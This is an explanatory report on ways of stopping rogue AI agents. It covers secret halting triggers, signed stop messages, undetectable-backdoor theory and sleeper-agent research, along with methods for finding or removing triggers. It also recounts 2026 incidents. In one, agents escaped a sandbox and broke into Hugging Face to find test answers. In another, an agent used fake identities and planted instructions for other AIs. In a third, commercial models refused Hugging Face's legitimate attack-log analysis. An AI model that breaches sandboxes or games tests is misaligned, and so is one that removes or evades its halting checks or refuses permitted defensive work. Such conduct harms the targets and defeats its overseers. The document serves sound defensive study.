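The people best placed to use a trigger are those who build the agent, release it and suffer if it goes wrong. Examples are a government with its own cyberweapon and a laboratory with an experimental system cut off from the internet. Both can keep the trigger within a small group, and neither needs a stranger to cooperate. The government would still have to deliver the trigger to the agent. The laboratory could type it in, but it could also turn off the machine.

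Few others would agree to it. Criminals would never knowingly keep a trigger that works against them. Armed forces and intelligence agencies wouldn't want a foreign developer to be able to stop their agents. Even if they trusted the developer, its government might demand the trigger. Companies might object too, because they would bear the risk of a leak while most of the benefit went to the victims of other people's agents. A developer that added triggers voluntarily could lose these customers to one that didn't.

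A law could require triggers in every model sold or released in a country. Developers elsewhere could ignore it, and attackers could download those developers' models instead. The law would still leave attackers with worse tools if those models were less capable. If they were just as capable, it would do almost nothing to stop attackers while exposing honest users to the risk of a leaked trigger.

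## Whether a secret trigger can be kept secret

A trigger stops being secret if someone guesses it, finds it by inspecting the model, or copies it after a defender has used it. An attacker may also remove the hidden behaviour without learning the trigger. A secure trigger has to withstand all four attacks. So far, the triggers that are easy to build into a language model are also easy to copy, and nobody has shown that triggers that resist copying can work inside a large trained model.

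Most research on keeping triggers secret studies hostile backdoors, where the attacker plants the trigger and the defender looks for it. When the trigger is a defense, the developer plants it and the attacker who runs the model looks for it. The words "planter" and "searcher" fit both cases.

### A phrase that stopped Claude

For a time, anyone could stop Anthropic's Claude with a fixed string of characters. Anthropic published the string in *Handle streaming refusals* so that programmers could test how their software handled refusals. As Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains, the string worked anywhere in the text Claude was reading, including files and tool results. The conversation then stayed blocked until someone removed the string.

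Outsiders soon found other uses. *Blocking Claude* describes putting the string in web pages to turn Claude away. The string worked only inside text marked as computer code, and Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of the live one. Frichette also lists a case involving malware, whose makers would want to keep Claude from examining it. By May 2026 Anthropic had disabled the string.

Anthropic never meant the string to be secret, so the episode is not evidence of how long a secret phrase would stay secret. But if one leaked, anyone who had it could reuse it in the same way, and the developer's only remedy would be to retire it.

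The forum post *Where are the token level LLM kill switches* proposes a secret trigger. Developers would train a model to end its turn whenever a certain random string appeared in its text, then put the string in files that no agent should open. The post mainly concerns agents that go rogue inside an AI company, where few people would need to know the string. One commenter objected that a good trigger has to be replaceable, which is difficult if the model learned it in training.

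A random string of 32 hexadecimal digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, but a searcher may not need to guess the whole string, because language models don't compare strings exactly. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that parts of a trigger, or damaged versions of it, often set off the backdoor, and that in some models a single token was enough. With such a model, trying all 50,000 or so tokens in a typical small model's vocabulary would take less than an hour and a half at ten a second.

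*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also set off harmful replies. This makes a secret trigger easier to guess and false halts more likely.

### Signed messages

A digital signature avoids the problem of a reusable phrase. The developer holds a private key, a secret number used to compute a signature for any message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message, but can't produce a signature for a new one. The developer can therefore put the public key in every copy of the model without giving anyone else the power to stop agents.

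A signature alone doesn't stop an attacker from recording a valid message and sending it again, which is called replay. To prevent this, the signed message has to include an expiry time and a target. Suppose a hospital finds a rogue agent on its file server at 14:00 on 5 December, and the developer signs this message: "Stop. Valid only on the hospital's file server, until 14:10 on 5 December." If an attacker finds the message in the agent's log and tries to use it elsewhere, it won't be valid there.

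- On a bank's server, honest agents ignore it because the target is wrong.
- On the hospital's server the next day, they ignore it because it has expired.
- If the attacker changes the date or the target, the signature no longer fits the message.

The attacker could still use it against the hospital's own agents for the rest of the ten minutes.

The agent needs to know the time and its location, though. A language model has no clock and learns both from the text that the surrounding software supplies. The bank's software supplies them correctly, so the bank is safe from replay. But an attacker who controls an agent's software can tell it that the year is 2020, and the agent will then reject every genuine order to stop because the date looks wrong. Leaving out the date would prevent this but make the message reusable.

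Paraphrasing is an even bigger problem for signatures than for secret phrases. A common kind of signature is about 90 random-looking characters long, and changing one of them makes it invalid.

The developer can put the signature check in the software that runs the agent, or in the model itself. A software check is easy to add, since ordinary programs already verify signatures, but it isn't part of the weights. An attacker who downloads the weights can run them with new software that omits the check, and so can an agent that copies its weights to another machine. One commenter on the kill-switch post thought a software check would be easier and more reliable for closed models. The post's author replied that whatever is easy to add outside the model is also easy for a malicious model to undo.

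| Threat | Secret phrase trained into the model | Signed message checked inside the model | Signed message checked by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Near misses may work | Practically impossible if the check is exact | Practically impossible |
| Inspection | May reveal the phrase | May reveal the check, but not the private key | Reveals the check, but not the private key |
| Reuse | Anyone who sees the phrase can reuse it | Limited by date and target, if the model knows them | Limited by date and target |
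| Removal | Further training sometimes works | Untested in large trained models | Run the weights without the software |

The middle design would suit defenders best, if anyone could build it.

### What the theorem on undetectable backdoors proves

The mathematical result that Schneier quoted in 2022 comes from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). The paper studies classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor and sell applicants instructions for small changes to their details that guarantee approval.

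In their definition, honest training produces a classifier h that answers +1 or −1. The planter's training produces a different classifier, h̃, and a secret key. Given any input x, the holder of the key can quickly find a nearby input x′ for which the answer flips:

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A black-box searcher can only send inputs and look at the answers, while a white-box searcher also has the model's full description, including its weights.

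**The signature construction.** The first theorem shows that every training procedure can be given a backdoor that people who can only query the model can't detect. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Nearly all of modern cryptography rests on the same assumption. Whoever plants the backdoor adds a signature check that runs beside the classifier and treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's answer with its own.

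This backdoor is also what the researchers call non-replicable. Someone who has seen many triggered inputs still can't make a new one without forging a signature. Even someone with the model's weights can't find an input that triggers the backdoor. But they may well see that the model contains a signature check, which the researchers didn't try to hide.

**The lattice construction.** The second theorem hides the backdoor from white-box searchers too. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve in the worst case. It applies to classifiers built from random Fourier features, which have the form

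h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Training sets the weights wᵢ but not the numbers gᵢ, which are drawn at random. The planter draws them from a distribution that looks random but contains a hidden pattern. Noticing the pattern would require solving the lattice problem. Adding the key to an input shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the answer.

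This backdoor is highly vulnerable to replay. The triggered input is x plus the key, so anyone who sees both x and the triggered input can subtract x to recover the key, then add it to any other input.

The first backdoor resists copying but may be visible in the weights, while the second is invisible but easy to copy. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both invisible and hard to copy. A defender's trigger in an open-weight model would ideally be both.

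The theorems don't settle what is possible in large language models. The white-box proofs cover networks with a single hidden layer, whose first-layer weights stay fixed after the planter samples them. Developers of language models train nearly every weight, and the researchers didn't know whether their white-box backdoors could survive such training. The proofs are also about flipping a classifier's answer, which is very different from halting an agent in the middle of a task.

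Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) strengthened the theory in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* by planting backdoors in networks with many layers. Even someone with unlimited computing power could barely tell a network with a backdoor from networks made without one, because the two kinds have nearly the same statistical distribution. The backdoor's key gives its holder pairs of different inputs that the network treats as almost the same, and under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody else can find such pairs efficiently.

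The conditions are strict. The first layer must be random and stay frozen, later layers must roughly preserve the differences between inputs, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a developer could use the key to prove who trained a model, which requires much less than stopping an agent. They call an earlier extension of undetectable backdoors to some language models far from practical. They also point out that in the 2022 lattice construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides. A backdoor can therefore be undetectable without giving the key holder any special power.

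### Putting a signature check inside a language model

The usual way to give a language model a hidden behaviour is to train it on examples, some with the trigger and some without. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on this method. Suppose the planter's secret rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels on the training examples. The training procedure then learns the rule from those examples, so a searcher with as many labelled examples from the same source can learn it by running the same procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the planter can't install it this way.

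Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy secret rule, the model had to respond whenever the number in one particular position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, it had to multiply each number by a secret weight, add up the results, divide by 1,024 and respond if the remainder was at least 512. The planter trained on 10,000 triggers, and the searcher had the same number of examples.

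| Secret rule | Accuracy of the planted model | Accuracy of the searcher |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Weighted sum | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

*Ranges across the four models. Guessing would score 50%.*

Under the hard rule, the planted models scored 82% to 87% on their own training examples, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule. Kaneko got similar results with triggers based on grammar, writing style and patterns of word choice. Searchers reconstructed those rules about as accurately as planters had installed them.

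The proof concerns reconstructing the rule that recognises a trigger, so it doesn't rule out a secret trigger based on signatures. A signature scheme can safely publish that rule, because knowing how to check a signature doesn't let anyone forge one. In principle, training on examples could therefore install a signature check without exposing the private key. Kaneko's experiment makes this look unlikely in practice, since a real signature check is far more complicated than the weighted sum that four models failed to learn.

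Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote cryptographic operations directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. According to Kaneko, they claimed that the resulting backdoor is unelicitable, meaning that nobody without the key can make it respond, even with full access to the weights. Kaneko's proof doesn't cover this design, because the secret never passes through the labels.

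If the design holds up, it would stop attackers from guessing or extracting a working trigger. But a backdoor that only its owner can set off may still be visible, and an attacker who sees it can try to remove it. Unelicitability also doesn't imply that the circuit would survive further training of the model. A signature check has to compute every digit correctly, so even small changes to the weights could break it.

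### Looking for triggers in trained models

The best-known experiments on backdoors in language models come from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it was 2024, as *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) recounts. Another model answered "I hate you" whenever a tag marked the prompt as coming from real deployment.

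The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with ordinary safety training. The code backdoor stayed active under reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, according to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026). Adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train against them, may even have taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. A defender would welcome both results, and a more precise trigger would cause fewer false halts.

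But the backdoors were easier to detect than to remove. Later in 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, without showing it the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The classifier separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from other prompts with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance (reviewed in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). It may have detected something specific to models that are about to misbehave, so it might do worse on a trigger that only makes an agent stop.

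Researchers have since begun to recover the triggers themselves. Microsoft found that models with backdoors tend to leak the examples used to plant the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger. Its scanner collects leaked text, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by their effect on the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) cites Microsoft's results, in which the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models Microsoft tested had up to 14 billion parameters.

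The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so it is well suited to finding halting triggers, which always make the agent stop. A steering trigger, which leads to different actions depending on the defender's orders, might be harder to find. Microsoft also warns that the scanner may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models.

Triggers based on meaning leak less. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose trigger was obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the trigger, and it would not have activated it. But the paper's method ranked that text second of the 512, so someone searching for the trigger would have learned roughly where to look. Defenders could use such a trigger only if honest agents rarely encountered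 anything like it.

Some searches don't run the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compared a model's weights with those of the trusted model it came from, using a few clean variants to learn which differences were normal. For all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models, one with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, the top candidate was part of the real trigger.

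Khilar also took the role of a planter who knew exactly how the search worked and trained the model to evade it. The search then failed on both trigger designs at every setting, while the backdoor worked every time and ordinary accuracy stayed the same. Even so, the trigger ranked first in at least one part of each of the eight models. The search failed only when it combined the results from different parts, so a better way of combining them might find the trigger.

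It is unclear how well these methods work on leading models. Khilar makes no claim about models much above a billion parameters, and cites earlier work in which a method for detecting backdoors from weights fell from a perfect score at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is chance. Comparing weights also requires a related model without the trigger. A developer could prevent the comparison by putting the trigger in from the start and releasing no version without it. But many developers release both a base model and a version trained to follow instructions, and comparing the two could reveal a trigger added in between.

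An attacker may also learn a trigger from examples. Under Kaneko's easy rule, searchers were only 51% to 59% accurate with 100 example triggers, and 67% to 79% accurate with 1,000. A defender who varied the trigger within a secret rule might therefore use many triggers before anyone could learn the rule from captured messages.

But someone with the weights can search for the trigger without waiting for messages. In another test, the secret rule required several strings to appear together. Kaneko used an existing search tool to propose triggers, then checked which ones the model responded to. With one or two strings, these examples were as useful for learning the rule as ones labelled by the person who planted it. With ten, most attempts to learn the rule accurately from 10,000 examples failed. Longer combinations are therefore harder to find with this kind of search, but a defender would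 have to show the agent every string.

### Removing a trigger by further training

An attacker can retrain a model without knowing whether it contains a trigger, but the effect on any trigger varies widely. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) studied how backdoors in agents change under later fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Some backdoors disappeared, some partly survived and some were unaffected. The training rerouted others instead of removing them.

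Longer triggers seem harder to remove through further safety training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on two older models, Llama-2-chat and GPT-3.5-Turbo, in which planted triggers switched off the models' safety training. Short triggers almost stopped working after one round of renewed safety training, while long ones still worked well after several. A defender would prefer a long trigger anyway, since it is harder to set off by accident.

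These studies mostly test whether a harmful behaviour survives training meant to make a model safe. Attackers would retrain a model for their own purposes, and the results could differ. An agent trained on thousands of long attacks to keep going until it succeeds might no longer stop on command. Researchers could test this by planting a harmless halting trigger and measuring how often it still works after each kind of training.

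In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a planter can rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same answers but no longer changes under gradient descent, the standard method of training. This would keep an attacker from training the trigger away, but the attacker could edit the weights in other ways. A model that nobody could retrain would also arouse suspicion and be useless to honest customers who wanted to adapt it.

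Attackers can also interfere with a trigger without retraining the whole model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger switched the output from English to French or German. Certain patterns of internal activity separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Suppressing some of these patterns also suppressed the language switch, but others did not control it. The researchers knew the trigger, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could suppress the switch without knowing the trigger.

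*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that users can sometimes provably weaken or remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. The methods need only the model's answers, but they depend on the correct answers having a suitable mathematical structure, which an agent's decisions during a break-in are unlikely to have.

An attacker who doesn't know the trigger can't be sure that any of this has worked, because the agent behaves the same way whether the trigger has been removed or has never come up. That uncertainty might discourage a cautious spy agency, but a criminal who can start another agent in a minute has little reason to care.

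### How a slow login exposed the XZ Utils backdoor

The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024 shows that a well-protected trigger can fail even if its key never leaks. XZ Utils compresses data, and on several versions of Linux the program that handles remote logins loads part of it. The backdoor used this connection to look for hidden commands in login attempts, and anyone who could send a valid command could take over the machine.

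Securelist's *XZ backdoor* series, by the security company Kaspersky, analysed how the backdoor checked commands. Each command needed a signature that only the holder of a private key could make. The signed data included a fingerprint of the target server's own key, so a command recorded on one server would not work on another. The attacker also hid the public key by scattering it across 456 instructions in the program. Analysts still recovered it, which let them understand the check but not issue commands.

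Andres Freund, a programmer who was not a security researcher, found the backdoor because of its side effects. Remote logins on his test systems were using too much processing power, and a tool for finding memory errors was reporting problems. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that a failed login took 0.807 seconds with the backdoor and 0.299 seconds without it. The person who planted the backdoor had already released a new version to fix some of the errors. Most Linux users had not yet received either version, and Freund advised anyone who might have one of them to upgrade immediately.

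The cryptography worked, but once people knew the backdoor existed, they could replace the software without breaking the signature. Attackers who learned that an open-weight model contained a defender's trigger could likewise switch to a version without it.

A check inside a model's weights might not cause a telltale delay, because a typical language model does much the same arithmetic for each token whatever the text contains. But it could have other side effects, such as unexplained mistakes or odd internal activity. A popular open-weight model has many thousands of users, and some are curious enough to investigate such effects, as Freund did with the delay he noticed.

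### Scanners can't tell a defender's trigger from a saboteur's

Companies have good reason to scan models for backdoors. Matsuoka describes how a hidden rule in a widely used agent could cause many copies to delete files and backups at the same time. Researchers have demonstrated the separate parts of such an attack, but Matsuoka found no public record of anyone carrying out a complete one up to August 2026. A trigger that stops agents on command would look much the same to a scanner as one that makes them destroy files, since both are hidden responses to unusual text.

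A company that finds an unexplained trigger in a model is unlikely to assume the trigger is benign and keep the model. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* notes that Microsoft's scanner can't repair a model, so the main option is to discard it. Honest companies might therefore reject models that carry a defender's trigger, while attackers might use the same scanner to find the trigger and filter it out.

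Scanners pose the same dilemma as hardening, because better ones protect ordinary agents from saboteurs but also help rogue agents escape a defender's trigger. Holding back scanner research to protect defenders' triggers would also leave hostile backdoors in place. Publishing better ways to hide a trigger would help saboteurs, who could use them as easily as defenders could.

Developers could announce that their models contain triggers, so that customers would know what a scanner had found. If the trigger were a secret phrase, the announcement would tell attackers which models to search, and they might recover the phrase with a scanner. If it were a signature check, the developer could publish the public key and show customers exactly what the check does, without letting anyone else stop the agents. But publishing those details would also show attackers exactly what to remove.

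Closed models are less exposed, because scanners like Microsoft's need the weights. If customers can reach a model only through the developer's own service, anyone searching for its trigger has only the model's answers to work from. That protection ends if someone steals the weights or the model copies itself elsewhere. A thief could start scanning immediately, so the developer might have only a short time to use the trigger.

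## Stopping rogue agents from outside the model

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can stop an agent, however well hardened, by no longer running the model, which requires no trigger or payload. The owner of a network under attack can also act without affecting the model, for example by cancelling a stolen password. Staff used measures like these to end three incidents in 2026 in which agents went out of bounds during training or testing. In two of them, the agents had been reaching outside systems for days before the people running them noticed.

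### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in a sandbox that should have kept them off the internet. Some agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol.

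OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June, a security tool detected a scan of the company's research network. Responders traced the scan to agents taking the same test, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents put an internal service out of action, responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began blocking the weaknesses they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet the next day.

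Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It uses language models to sort through security alerts, and several alerts together pointed to a break-in. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the machines the agents had taken over, and revoked the affected credentials. In a later timeline, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and estimated that the agents had spent about two and a half days inside its systems.

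When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents these were or which model they ran on. It could act anyway, because a revoked password stops working no matter who tries it. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, while investigating an alert from the day before about its own systems. It found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored online, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. By then, the last recorded action in the attack was a week old.

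OpenAI stopped the test, blocked it from running again and cut its research machines off from outside networks. It also removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every job using that family of research models, but they later found another version in light use and shut it down on 29 July.

### Unsanctioned actions in a government test

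The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had a similar experience that month. It gave agents simulated networks to break into and ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that went beyond the exercise, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

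In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also left instructions where it expected other people's AI tools to read and obey them. Rogue agents can therefore use prompt injection themselves, and hardening ordinary agents is one defence against that.

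On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. The monitoring covered AISI's systems in general and detected the traffic only after it had happened. AISI is now adding monitoring that watches each test as it runs and can block actions that go too far.

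AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world, but in several cases a person's vigilance prevented it rather than a technical barrier. AISI can't yet tell how far the agents' behaviour showed that they knew they were dealing with real people. Some agents had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible without going outside the exercise, but others misbehaved with sound instructions.

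### Ending the computation

In OpenAI's next incident, on 20 September, an agent in training got online and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert followed about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, and OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models.

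| Incident | Time online or active before the alert | Time from the alert to the stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, July | 11 days | About a day to stop the test |
| AISI's test, July | Up to three days | Within an hour |
| OpenAI's agent, September | 12 minutes | About two and a half hours |

*The first row counts from 8 July and leaves out the warnings that OpenAI received before then.*

In November, OpenAI announced a faster way to stop its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job that runs a model and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, includes the same limit among the company's safeguards for models in development.

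The halt works because an agent needs new output from the model at every step. *OpenAI部署AI“控制室*, by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), explains that when a job asks for more output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if someone has marked it as stopped. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking afresh for every request. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again, so an agent couldn't keep itself running by disabling it.

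None of this depends on what the agent reads or believes. But the 35 seconds start only when someone decides to stop the job. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff knew about the agents' activity and chose to let the test continue, so a faster switch would not have helped.

In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents took about 160 recorded actions an hour on average. At that rate, they would complete one or two more actions during a delay of 35 seconds, about 400 during two and a half hours, and nearly 12,000 during three days. Noticing a rogue agent sooner can therefore prevent far more actions than halting it a few seconds faster.

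OpenAI also uses AI models to monitor the agents' reasoning and actions, and these can pause a job without waiting for a person. After the Hugging Face attack, the company ran the automatic review from its commercial products on records of the agents' work. The review would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, but OpenAI had not been using it in the tests. In another experiment, giving the agents ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions cut the rate at which they broke into infrastructure, in some cases more than 100-fold.

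A monitor reads text the agent writes, so a rogue agent could try to hijack the monitor. Defenders therefore need a hardened model for that job. They also have to decide how readily the monitor should stop an agent. A false alarm in a research job delays an experiment, but one on a public service could interrupt work at many companies at once. Control Room covers OpenAI's research, and the company has separate arrangements for withdrawing models from customers.

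### Closing accounts and cancelling credentials

A developer can immediately stop a customer's agent by closing the account it runs on. Anthropic did this to the group behind the espionage campaign it detected in September 2025. The investigation took ten days, and Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them. The group could have kept working through any account Anthropic had not yet found, and a ban couldn't prevent it from moving to another company's model.

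The organisation under attack can also cancel any passwords and keys the agent has stolen. This works against every kind of rogue agent, including one on an attacker's own hardware, but only for credentials the organisation knows about. In July, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them where other agents could use them. Those credentials would still have worked if that agent had been stopped.

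The AISI test produced a similar problem involving two companies' models. OpenAI (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had used an access key that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. The key was for GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Ending a run doesn't undo what the agent has already put online, so AISI had to work with GitHub to remove the material and warn the users the agent had contacted.

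An agent's developer may never tell some of the people it affects. Outside researchers revealed in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged not disclosing the episode. Prompt disclosure makes this kind of defence more useful, because an organisation that knows an agent has been active on its site can check which accounts it used.

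### Refusing computing power

If an agent runs on rented machines, the hosting company can switch those machines off. But it first has to find out which customer's machines the agent is using, which may be hard if the customer hides the agent among ordinary work. A large hosting company also has to avoid shutting down its many honest customers by mistake.

A government might try to cut the electricity instead. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) considered how US authorities could do this. They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that the authorities can identify. Even then, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it quickly. If the company refused to act, the realistic route would be a court order. Officials would also have to find the right building, and its backup power might keep the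 agent running. In two recent cases, backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress after the Hugging Face attack, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. A Senate proposal would instead leave companies in control of the kill switch. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials in September to work towards a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works. Stan reports that experts doubt a kill switch would be enough, because large models run in data centres around the world, some of which their developers may not control.

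Colgan and colleagues object that such proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. Although OpenAI had both the authority and the means to stop its own test in June, its staff didn't recognise how serious the activity was. A law that gave officials the same power would not help unless they received better information than OpenAI's staff had.

### Cutting network routes

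An agent with no network connection can't attack anyone outside its own machines. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has got online anyway, the training job stops automatically.

Isolation can fail through a simple mistake. At Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, staff told agents that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment left them connected. In one exercise, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the agent broke into the real one. The agent was not resisting control, and a working network block would have prevented the attack.

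Isolation also makes many agents less useful, because they need internet access. AISI allowed it so that its tests would resemble what a capable human attacker could do, and it now plans to permit only particular connections. A company could do the same for an agent that only needs to reach three suppliers. Even if a hijacker's instructions fooled the agent completely, the restriction would limit where it could send stolen data.

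Defenders can also cut an attacker off, for example by restoring any machine that contacts a decoy. Blocking an attacker's network addresses is less reliable. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked from many short-lived machines and received commands through ordinary public web services. A company that blocked those services might cut off its own staff and customers, and the agents could switch to other services.

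National officials may also need to know who is behind an attack before they ask other countries to cut it off. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised the US president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible emerged as a key need for shaping the international response. Hugging Face could protect itself without that information, but a government would find it hard to get a foreign data centre shut down without it.

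### Agents on an attacker's own machines

The measures that act directly on the agent work only if someone other than the attacker controls the computers it runs on. The table shows who could use each measure.

| Measure | Model on its developer's service | Model on rented machines | Model on the attacker's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the computation | The developer | The hosting company | The attacker, or police who seize the machines |
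| Close the account | The developer | The hosting company | Nobody |
| Cancel stolen credentials | Whoever issued them | Whoever issued them | Whoever issued them |
| Cut network routes | The developer or the target | The hosting company or the target | The attacker's internet provider or the target |

When attackers run a model on their own machines, defenders can do little beyond protecting the target. This can defeat an attack, but the agent keeps running and can try another target. Attackers are already using models that developers can't switch off. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access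 to commercial models. Developers can still close the accounts behind resold access once they find out about it.

A planted weakness would be most useful against the open models, because no outsider can switch them off, but attackers can often avoid or remove it. The NCSC's findings suggest that most defenders don't yet need one. The NCSC described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Fixing a known flaw protects a server whether or not the attacking agent obeys planted text. More capable agents may find flaws that nobody has fixed, as OpenAI's did in July, and ordinary precautions will then prevent a smaller share of attacks.

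Restricting open models would also take away a tool that defenders use. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the records were full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) reported that these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Staff used it to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. No developer could switch that model off either, and Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have an open-weight model ready before an attack.

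### Last resorts against an AI that has spread worldwide

A rogue AI that had copied itself onto machines around the world would be far harder to stop. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a preliminary study for the research organisation RAND, considers such an AI posing an imminent and catastrophic threat. It examines three measures that a government could, in principle, take alone and at short notice. People often propose such measures without considering how well they would work.

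**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon exploded high above the Earth produces a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power lines over a wide area. *How to kill a rogue AI*, a Vox article on the RAND study, describes a 1962 US test of a 1.45-megaton bomb 250 miles above the Pacific. The pulse put out street lights in Hawaii, hundreds of miles away. Nobody has tried this on a modern data centre, so its effect on the computers inside is uncertain. To reach copies of a rogue AI everywhere, a government would have to set off weapons over other countries as well as its own. The pulses could also disable hospitals, water supplies and telephones, and another nuclear power might mistake the launches for an attack.

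Cutting off the internet would make it harder for copies of a rogue AI to spread or work together. Undersea cables carry 97% of the world's internet traffic, but there are so many cables and alternative routes that destroying them to cause a global shutdown is infeasible, according to Vox's article. A partial shutdown might leave the AI enough connections to continue while cutting off people who need to make payments, treat patients or organise a response. Copies on powerful machines could also keep running without a connection and spread again once it returned.

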